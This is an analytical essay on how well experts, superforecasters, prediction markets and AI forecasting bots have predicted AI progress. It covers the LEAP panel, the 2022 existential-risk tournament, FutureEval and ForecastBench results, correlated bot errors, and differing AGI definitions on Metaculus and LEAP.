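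Alongside the experts, LEAP surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, calls the superforecasters "historically accurate forecasters", but they built that record mainly on geopolitics. Most of the members of the public had been keen participants in earlier research. The institute weights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for age or education but probably not for an unusual willingness to take surveys.

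Not all LEAP participants answer every survey. *Wave 2* (2025) had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. About 82% of the experts responded, which is a good rate for busy people.

The experts' fields seem to matter little. When the institute compared pairs of expert groups across its early questions, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20, so adding more economists or engineers would hardly move the median. Experts within each field still disagree a great deal. The most confident quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, while the least confident quarter gave 30% or less.

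### Does an unrepresentative crowd matter?

A crowd can be very unrepresentative and still forecast well. Crane and Strumpf model the bias in a market price as the product of two quantities. One is how far the traders, weighted by money, differ from the population in some characteristic, such as political party. The other is how strongly that characteristic affects what traders believe will happen. If either is zero, that characteristic does not bias the price.

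In the election data, Kalshi's traders differed from voters, but prices didn't reflect the difference. Kalshi's volume came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet 60% of it backed Republican positions. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Those who made more than 5,000 trades supplied 79% of the volume, leaned towards Trump and earned the highest returns. Trump's win inflated those returns, but it can't explain why heavy traders' positions had so little to do with where they lived. Men and women made profits at about the same rate.

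Interest in AI is probably the characteristic to worry about on AI questions. People who expect rapid progress have more reason to read about AI and to forecast it, so neither quantity in the model is likely to be zero. In a prediction market, someone who thinks the enthusiasts are wrong can profit by betting against them, but on Metaculus that person can only add one forecast to the median.

That correction also requires traders who know something the crowd doesn't. Without them, prices can stay too high, as they did in Manifold's markets on users' personal goals. Chen and colleagues examined 6,150 of these markets and found overpricing within a day of opening even when the user whose goal it was never traded, so other people caused it. Traders quickly pushed prices on public events down towards the rate at which such events usually happen, but they mostly didn't do this for personal goals.

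The error did not appear when the user named an unwelcome outcome, such as falling ill. People who had previously interacted with the user made no better forecasts than strangers. Correction came late and largely from the users. Their orders accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% in markets on public events.

An AI company's announced launch date is similar, since outsiders can see the goal but not the progress. If the same thing happens, crowds will be too optimistic about launches. The study did not test this, and errors in forecasting AI's abilities have mostly been underestimates.

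### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest early comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and paid them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and 38 of those questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

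The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
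| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

As yes-or-no forecasts, these have average Brier scores of about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The comparison is a little unfair to both groups because it scores only things that happened, which always favours whoever gave the higher probabilities.

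Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The superforecasters must therefore have been more accurate than the experts on some other topics, as they were on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

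The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI, which advanced quickly, and less accurate for climate technology, which didn't. The AI experts may have known something useful, but the results fit equally well with specialists simply being optimistic about their own subjects.

Combining forecasts mattered much more than who made them. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual, more than five times the gap between the groups. But the median did no better than a rule that continued the existing trend. Individual participants did worse than both that rule and one that assumed nothing would change, but they beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin.

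Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so the tournament's results so far don't show whether the more worried participants were better forecasters.

### LEAP's forecasts against events

LEAP began in June 2025, and several of its forecasts are already out of date. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a panel member who writes about AI, scored some of them in October. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better, and that only AI company leaders had been too optimistic, by a small margin.

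| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming tasks | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | For the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
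| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The most striking miss was on FrontierMath. Todd's forecast was more bullish than most of the panel's but still more than three years too slow. Only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public had expected AI to master the benchmark by the end of 2030.

Experts were too cautious about LiveCodeBench Pro, where models passed their median forecast for 2026 around the start of that year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The size of the experts' error depended on a handful of problems, which may also explain part of the gap between the two scores. A reader commenting on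 the institute's post pointed out that the relevant set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier leading models had solved only one each, but they had solved three different problems between them.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "horizon" by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks the model can complete. At an 80% success rate, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR then tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the record had reached 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd had forecast six hours by the end of the year and considered that on track in October.

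Scoring forecasts before their deadlines will turn up more that were too low than too high. Suppose one panellist predicts a score of 20% for the end of 2026 and another predicts 90%. If the record reaches 30% in March, the lower forecast is already wrong, but the higher one can't be judged wrong until the end of December. This doesn't excuse the FrontierMath forecasts, since a score of 94% leaves almost no room for anyone to have been too high. It does matter for revenue, because Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

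Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them were Todd's own. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and a longer list of dull questions would probably include more such successes.

The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a summer 2025 question about where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies from 1 to 10. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, the experts' by 0.20 and the public's by 0.07. The superforecasters also expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037. Discounting superforecasters on AI because of their 2022 forecasts therefore means judging them by views that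 many of them no longer hold.

Superforecasters were also the closest group on when AI would overtake them on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, they expected this by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that all three groups' dates were too late.

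### The Millennium Prize problems

In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Hardly anyone expected this so soon. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, cited by Todd, the median estimate for a feat of this kind was about 2054. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that as late as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

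Manifold, which is open to anyone, had been somewhat more bullish than LEAP's invited panel about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. In the summer of 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 31% chance of this happening before 2030, while LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave about 20%, even though LEAP's question also counted solutions that AI had substantially helped with. By May 2026, the price on Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, which was due to close at the end of 2027, was 27%. That market had 117 traders, so it is weak evidence that Manifold's crowd forecasts well, but its forecast looks better than most.

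Some of the low numbers reflect the rules for resolving the question more than doubts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains that LEAP counts a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute says it is, and Clay waits at least two years after publication. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, and that forecast may well prove right on the question as written. How badly the 5% forecasts missed depends on whether a similar rule applied to them.

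### Why were the forecasts too slow?

Superforecasters are known for starting from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. Mathematicians solved one Millennium problem in the 25 years after Clay announced the prizes, which suggests a rate of about 4% a year. Mayland thought even that was too high, since the problems had been open for about a century on average. A rate like this is a sensible guide while people are doing the mathematics, but it is of little use for predicting what AI will solve.

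However, the base rates didn't lead every forecaster to a low number. Mayland ended at 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be 18 months from solving one. Forecasters had to decide how far to trust Hassabis, who had a product to promote. Todd reckons that trusting such people would have worked rather well, because what AI company leaders promised within six months typically arrived in six to 18.

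The tournament results also suggest that the problem was choosing the wrong base rate. The rule that continued existing trends, which uses past growth as its base rate, did better than the individual participants.

Todd's own explanation concerns how people read those trends. When a benchmark score grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first step and expects another two points each time will forecast 12% after five steps. Someone who expects the score to double each time will forecast 64%. (Growth has to slow as the score approaches 100%, but by then the first person is far behind.)

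This explanation is incomplete, because LEAP's forecasters did allow for rapid growth in METR's time horizons. Going from 1.5 hours in April to the experts' 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months, while reaching Todd's six hours means doubling about every four months. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but growth turned out to be faster than those forecasts.

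People who forecast AI for fun tend to be excited about it, so one would normally expect self-selection to cause the opposite error, overestimating progress. A survey that AI Digest ran at the start of 2025 is a good test because its 421 participants came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

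| Measure | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
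| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts did not overestimate AI's abilities. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exact, and it was higher than Todd's LEAP forecast for the end of 2026. OpenAI's o3 model may have helped them, since it raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. But they expected only about half the revenue that the companies achieved.

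Within the group, the people who expected human-level machines soonest made the highest benchmark forecasts but were no more accurate than the others. If anything, those who expected such machines later did slightly better. Paying close attention to AI seems to have helped more than being excited about it, though it's hard to separate the two with one year of results.

An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated computing power, the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them largely by taking steady exponential trends seriously, however strange the implications. Their forecasts about politics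 and culture have been worse, so a good record on benchmarks is a weak reason to trust the same person on regulation or public opinion.

### Bad judgement or bad luck?

Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't think there is a problem with AI forecasting. The case for this view depends on the questions being closely related. If four advances each have a 10% chance and are independent, all four will happen about once in 10,000 tries. If a single speed-up in AI research would cause all four, they will happen together about one time in ten. The tournament's superforecasters gave their four advances an average chance of 9.7%, so they might have been well calibrated but unlucky once.

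A standard formula in statistics shows how little a long list of related misses may prove. When the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ with one another, the list is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.6, that comes to 1.6. Nobody has measured the correlation for these forecasts, but it is probably high. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability, and better models also bring in more revenue.

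Underestimates are harder to blame on bad luck when forecasters repeat them after a chance to update. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and again in 2023, and LEAP's panel did the same with other benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. If a good crowd is as likely to be too fast as too slow each time, it will be too slow three times in a row one time in eight, so the streak alone isn't strong evidence against these crowds. The size of the misses is stronger evidence, particularly on FrontierMath, where AI took about a year to reach a score that even a fairly bullish panellist had expected in 2030.

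Choosing more bullish forecasters wouldn't have prevented the surprises either. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, with events overall moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. But it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the extent to which AI was speeding up AI research was "very unexpected". The most bullish member of their team had previously given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. They all now expect it in 2027.

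The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. Some will test the forecasts of slower progress more fairly, because progress could still fall short. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

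## What changes when many of the forecasters are AI systems?

AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months, and they do it for a few dollars a question. Even questions that few people bother with can therefore get a decent forecast. But AI forecasters tend to make the same mistakes, so a large crowd of them is much less useful than the same number of independent forecasters. Nobody seems to have scored AI forecasters separately on questions about AI.

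### How an automated forecaster works

Most automated forecasters, or bots, are programs that put a question to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Metaculus runs some of the simplest ones itself. Each one gets a news summary from a search service and pastes it into a prompt with the question, its resolution criteria and the date. The published prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, then give a probability. The model's answers vary from run to run, so the program collects five and combines them.

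Better bots do more work at each step of forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the bot from the company Cassi splits a question into smaller ones, searches for material on each, and filters out old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final number. Metaculus surveyed entrants in its autumn 2025 bot tournament and found that the prize winners' bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the rest. Some winners also limited how extreme their forecasts could be, so that one confident misreading couldn't erase a season's gains.

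Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked a commercial bot from FutureSearch how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. A bot from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is encouraging, but it can't show that any of the forecasts is right, and the two bots may have relied on much the same sources.

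### How good are they?

The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, sets 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model. In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above them on the questions taken from forecasting platforms, but the institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

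FutureEval, a series of Metaculus tournaments, is a stricter test because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus compares the combined forecast of its Pro Forecasters with that of the ten best bots, which it picks using questions the Pros don't answer. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the correct answer a 57% chance and the Pros gave it a 70% chance.

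| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so two equally good teams would usually differ by more than this. That doesn't prove the teams are equal. In spring, when they shared 99 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Some individual Pros still outscore every bot, but their number fell from nine of ten in spring to four in summer.

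Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is mainly for people. One of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd in spring 2026, below the middle of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions. More elaborate bots have done much better. Preseen's bot came third in the same Cup, and on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports both Preseen's result and the summer standings. De Neufville works with Preseen and describes these results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

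Trading results are much less consistent. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days early in 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for four weeks and could choose from all the site's markets, the average loss was 1.1%. They also traded less there, and one never traded.

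A founder told Alexander that their company's bot had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Someone betting at fair odds would have at most about a one in 57,000 chance of doing that by luck. The result still isn't decisive evidence of skill, because with enough people trading, a few will be that lucky, and they are the ones who will have such results to report at conferences.

A good forecaster can lose money because a trade is profitable only if the forecast beats the market price by enough to cover fees and the gap between bid and ask. Returns also depend on how much the trader bets. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied five betting rules to one archive of a bot's Polymarket forecasts, and the returns ranged from a loss of 55.5% to a gain of 15.9%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always answering 50%, so a profit over a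 few dozen trades is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes what the July announcement showed. The superforecasters' answers on ForecastBench date from July 2024, when they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, reward looking up data more than judgement. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its complaint about the old baseline is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute listed the same problem among its caveats.

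That complaint mostly doesn't apply to FutureEval, whose human forecasts are fresh. Good Judgment's article even cited Metaculus' Pros as leading "by a large margin", but the spring results, published in September, showed that this was no longer true. But FutureEval doesn't require forecasters to update their forecasts either. If superforecasters gain their advantage by discussing a question and following it for months, neither benchmark would detect that advantage.

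Good Judgment's other main objection is that bots may be copying market prices. ForecastBench includes the current price in the prompt for some models, and Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. A reanalysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

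Across the whole leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than that. Cassi's bot and the superforecasters, who also had the prices, did better, so the best systems probably add something of their own. The Financial Times found less evidence of this when it tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers, while superforecasters beat both the system and the market.

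Copying makes agreement between platforms less reassuring. If Polymarket gives 62% and bots repeat that figure on Manifold and in a published AI forecast, a journalist will find three sources that agree, but only Polymarket's traders will have made their own estimate.

### How much does another bot add?

Bots are most useful on questions that few people forecast. The best entrants in Metaculus' autumn survey spent about $1.40 a question, so for about $14, ten such bots could answer a question that only 17 people have forecast. Bots can also profitably correct pricing errors too small to justify an evening of a person's research. This benefit is still mostly theoretical, because models that lose money, as Zhang and colleagues' did, probably don't make prices more accurate.

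Adding more bots helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) explain this using the standard identity that the squared error of an average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus a term for how much they disagree. Suppose two bots give 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while their average forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. If both bots had given 70%, averaging their forecasts would not have reduced the error.

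If n forecasters are equally accurate and unbiased, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the crowd's expected squared error as a share of one member's is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the errors of three models from different companies on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

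| Forecasters in the crowd | Error remaining if ρ = 0.2 | Error remaining if ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 79% |
| 100 | 21% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 77% |

If the bots' errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging ten bots leaves about 79% of a single bot's mean squared error, and averaging a thousand leaves about 77%. Averaging the ten-bot forecast with that of one forecaster who is as accurate as a single bot, but whose errors have a correlation of just 0.2 with the bots', would reduce the error to 55%.

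The difference between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation for any group on yes-or-no questions. The human range also comes from other research, and Spiro's models were older and had no search tool. But better models may not be more independent. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites a study of more than 300 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones had the most correlated errors.

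Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, found the same pattern on 113 FutureEval questions. Their best five-forecast team drew on four different models. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, while removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but it contributed more because its forecasts were less like the others'. The results have no confidence intervals, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

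Correlation explains why adding forecasters stops helping, but not why it made FutureEval's crowd worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The most likely reason is that most of the 274 were weak forecasters and outweighed the good ones. In spring, teams of two to ten bots had performed about equally well, and scores fell as Metaculus added lower-ranked bots.

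Averaging also can't remove a bias that all the models share. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of a Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro found no clear sign that such biases had spread to Metaculus' human forecasters in the months after ChatGPT's release, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one estimated.

### How platforms treat bots

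Metaculus does the most to separate bots' forecasts from people's. It runs separate bot tournaments with $50,000 in prizes per season, and according to its summer 2026 announcement, bots may enter the Metaculus Cup but can't win prizes there. On prediction markets, a bot's trade moves the price just as a person's does.

| Platform | How bots take part | What the published number includes |
|---|---|---|
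| Metaculus | Their own tournaments; the Cup, without prizes; Market Pulse tournaments, with prizes | People only, by default; bots have separate rankings |
| Manifold | Trading in ordinary markets | People's and bots' trades in one price |
| Kalshi and Polymarket | Trading through the exchanges' programming interfaces | People's and bots' trades in one price |
| Good Judgment | Staff use AI for drafting questions and reports | Superforecasters' forecasts, with people overseeing client work |
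| LEAP | No direct part, though panellists could consult a model | Answers from invited people |

Metaculus can exclude only the bots it knows about. Twenty undeclared bots, run by one person under separate accounts, would outnumber the 17 forecasters on a quiet question and could largely determine its median. On an exchange, splitting a bet among 20 accounts gains much less, because the price responds to the total amount bet. But 20 accounts trading on the same model's output can still look like broad agreement.

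AI still influences a combined forecast that excludes bots. Metaculus notes that human forecasters, including its Pros, also use language models, so the Pros' narrow lead over the bots may partly reflect how well people work with AI.

### Does this skill extend to questions about AI?

Nobody has shown that bots' forecasting skill carries over to questions about AI. FutureEval includes some of these questions, but Metaculus' published analysis doesn't score them separately. One of its examples, whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March, is more about a company's plans than about what AI can do. All the spring questions also resolved within about five months, so they don't measure how well bots forecast AI several years ahead.

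A separate score for AI questions from one season would be too imprecise to settle the matter. If ten of the 99 shared spring questions were about AI, the margin of error on those ten would be more than 11 points either way, compared with 3.6 for the full set. Metaculus would have to pool many seasons to narrow that margin, and the bots would change during that time.

There is some reason to expect bots to repeat people's mistakes about AI progress. The leading bots were as doubtful as the leading human forecasters that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Metaculus also instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice on most questions, but crowds have usually underestimated AI progress. Metaculus used the same prompt for all 65 bots in its spring comparison of models, so this instruction could make all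 their forecasts of AI progress too low.

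## How well do the platforms' questions capture what matters about AI?

The AI questions that platforms can settle most clearly are usually narrower than what readers want to know. For example, a platform can definitively settle which company's model tops the Arena ranking on 31 December, but readers would learn little from the answer about what AI can do. The question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2030 is closer to what people care about, but reasonable people could study the same AI system and disagree about whether it counts as AGI.

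People already disagree about whether AGI has been reached. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasts Huang's statement with recent research papers that reach the opposite conclusion, and notes that AGI has no universally accepted definition. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester declares that AGI has been reached, using a definition it had published 13 months earlier. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, while Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, disagreed and called for clearer milestones.

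A forecast about AGI is hard to score if it doesn't define the term. The last prediction in investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027", but Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't specify what would count as AGI. Benaich's report graded five of its ten predictions for the previous year as partly right. A platform that has to pay or score people needs to avoid such in-between results.

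One way to avoid ambiguous questions is to ask whether ten people who read the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome. A question about a number published by a named source usually passes this test. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes the test in its instructions to an AI system that checks draft questions. The system also checks details such as whether a threshold means "at least 50%" or "more than 50%".

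Traders seem to prefer narrow questions. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, scored Polymarket contracts by giving one point each for naming a source, a date and a quantity, and subtracting one for vague phrases. Of the contracts that scored three, 83% attracted at least $1,000 of trading, compared with 50.5% of those that scored zero. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that exchanges have a commercial as well as a practical reason to list narrow questions.

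### Metaculus' two questions on general AI

Metaculus defines "general AI" with lists of tests. Its two best-known questions date from around 2020, and several of their tests no longer distinguish remarkable AI systems from ordinary ones. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises the tests for "weakly general" AI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question that uses the stronger definition and reproduces its criteria in full.

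| Question | Test | Has it dated? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, by convincing judges that the AI is the human | Probably; GPT-4.5 reportedly passed an equivalent |
| Weaker | Score at least 90% on a Winograd Schema test, which requires everyday knowledge | Yes; GPT-3 reportedly did |
| Weaker | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Yes; GPT-4 reportedly did |
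| Weaker | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No |
| Stronger | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose the AI | No |
| Stronger | Assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, given instructions and a suitable robot body | No |
| Stronger | Score 90% on average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject | Almost certainly |
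| Stronger | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Almost certainly |

The three reported passes come from a February 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) summarises the post. Mollick counted only the Atari game as not yet passed. By contrast, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four because it was the only one with people actively trying to make the AI fail.

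The question requires one unified system to pass all the tests, so three different models passing three different tests doesn't settle it. In July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters gave a median date of September 2027 for such a system, with the middle half of their distribution running from September 2026 to November 2029. If Mollick is right, that date depends largely on when somebody gets a general-purpose model to play a 1984 video game, and few companies have a commercial reason to try. Few forecasters seem interested in the game either. Only 61 people had answered Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which requires an AI to learn the game in under half an hour.

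The stronger question has held up better because two of its four tests are still hard. An AI model that can score 94% on FrontierMath should have little trouble with MMLU's multiple-choice questions, although a faulty answer key in one subject could keep even a perfect model below 75% there. The robot test matters more, because an AI system that could do every office job but couldn't build the model Ferrari wouldn't count. The median forecast of November 2030 could therefore be too late for readers mainly interested in office work.

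The forecast could also be too early for a reader who has something more impressive in mind, since none of the four tests involves running a company or developing a drug. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* promised to resolve it Yes if calling the system that passed the tests AGI seemed absurd, and the price was 76%. Only seven people had traded, so the price is very weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable.

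### Why is LEAP's date two decades later?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about AGI in the spring of 2026, and the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050. They were forecasting something quite different from what Metaculus users were forecasting.

| | Metaculus, weaker | Metaculus, stronger | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must do | Pass four fairly narrow tests | Pass four broader tests, one of them with a robot | Outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation |
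| Cost limit | None | None | Five times the cost of human labour |
| Median | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Middle half | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 2039 to 2065 |

LEAP's system must also be on sale, and more than half of the panel must agree that it meets the definition. Metaculus would accept a developer's credible statement that an existing system can pass the four tests. Definitions this detailed are easy to misstate. The Forecasting Research Institute itself describes the threshold in a footnote as beating "the top human performance", which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

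The 2050 date also leaves out the experts' doubts about whether AGI will arrive at all. They gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100, then dated it on the assumption that it would. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and about a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the chance reaches 50% in roughly 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers. On that basis, the gap between LEAP and Metaculus' stronger question is about 27 years rather than 19.

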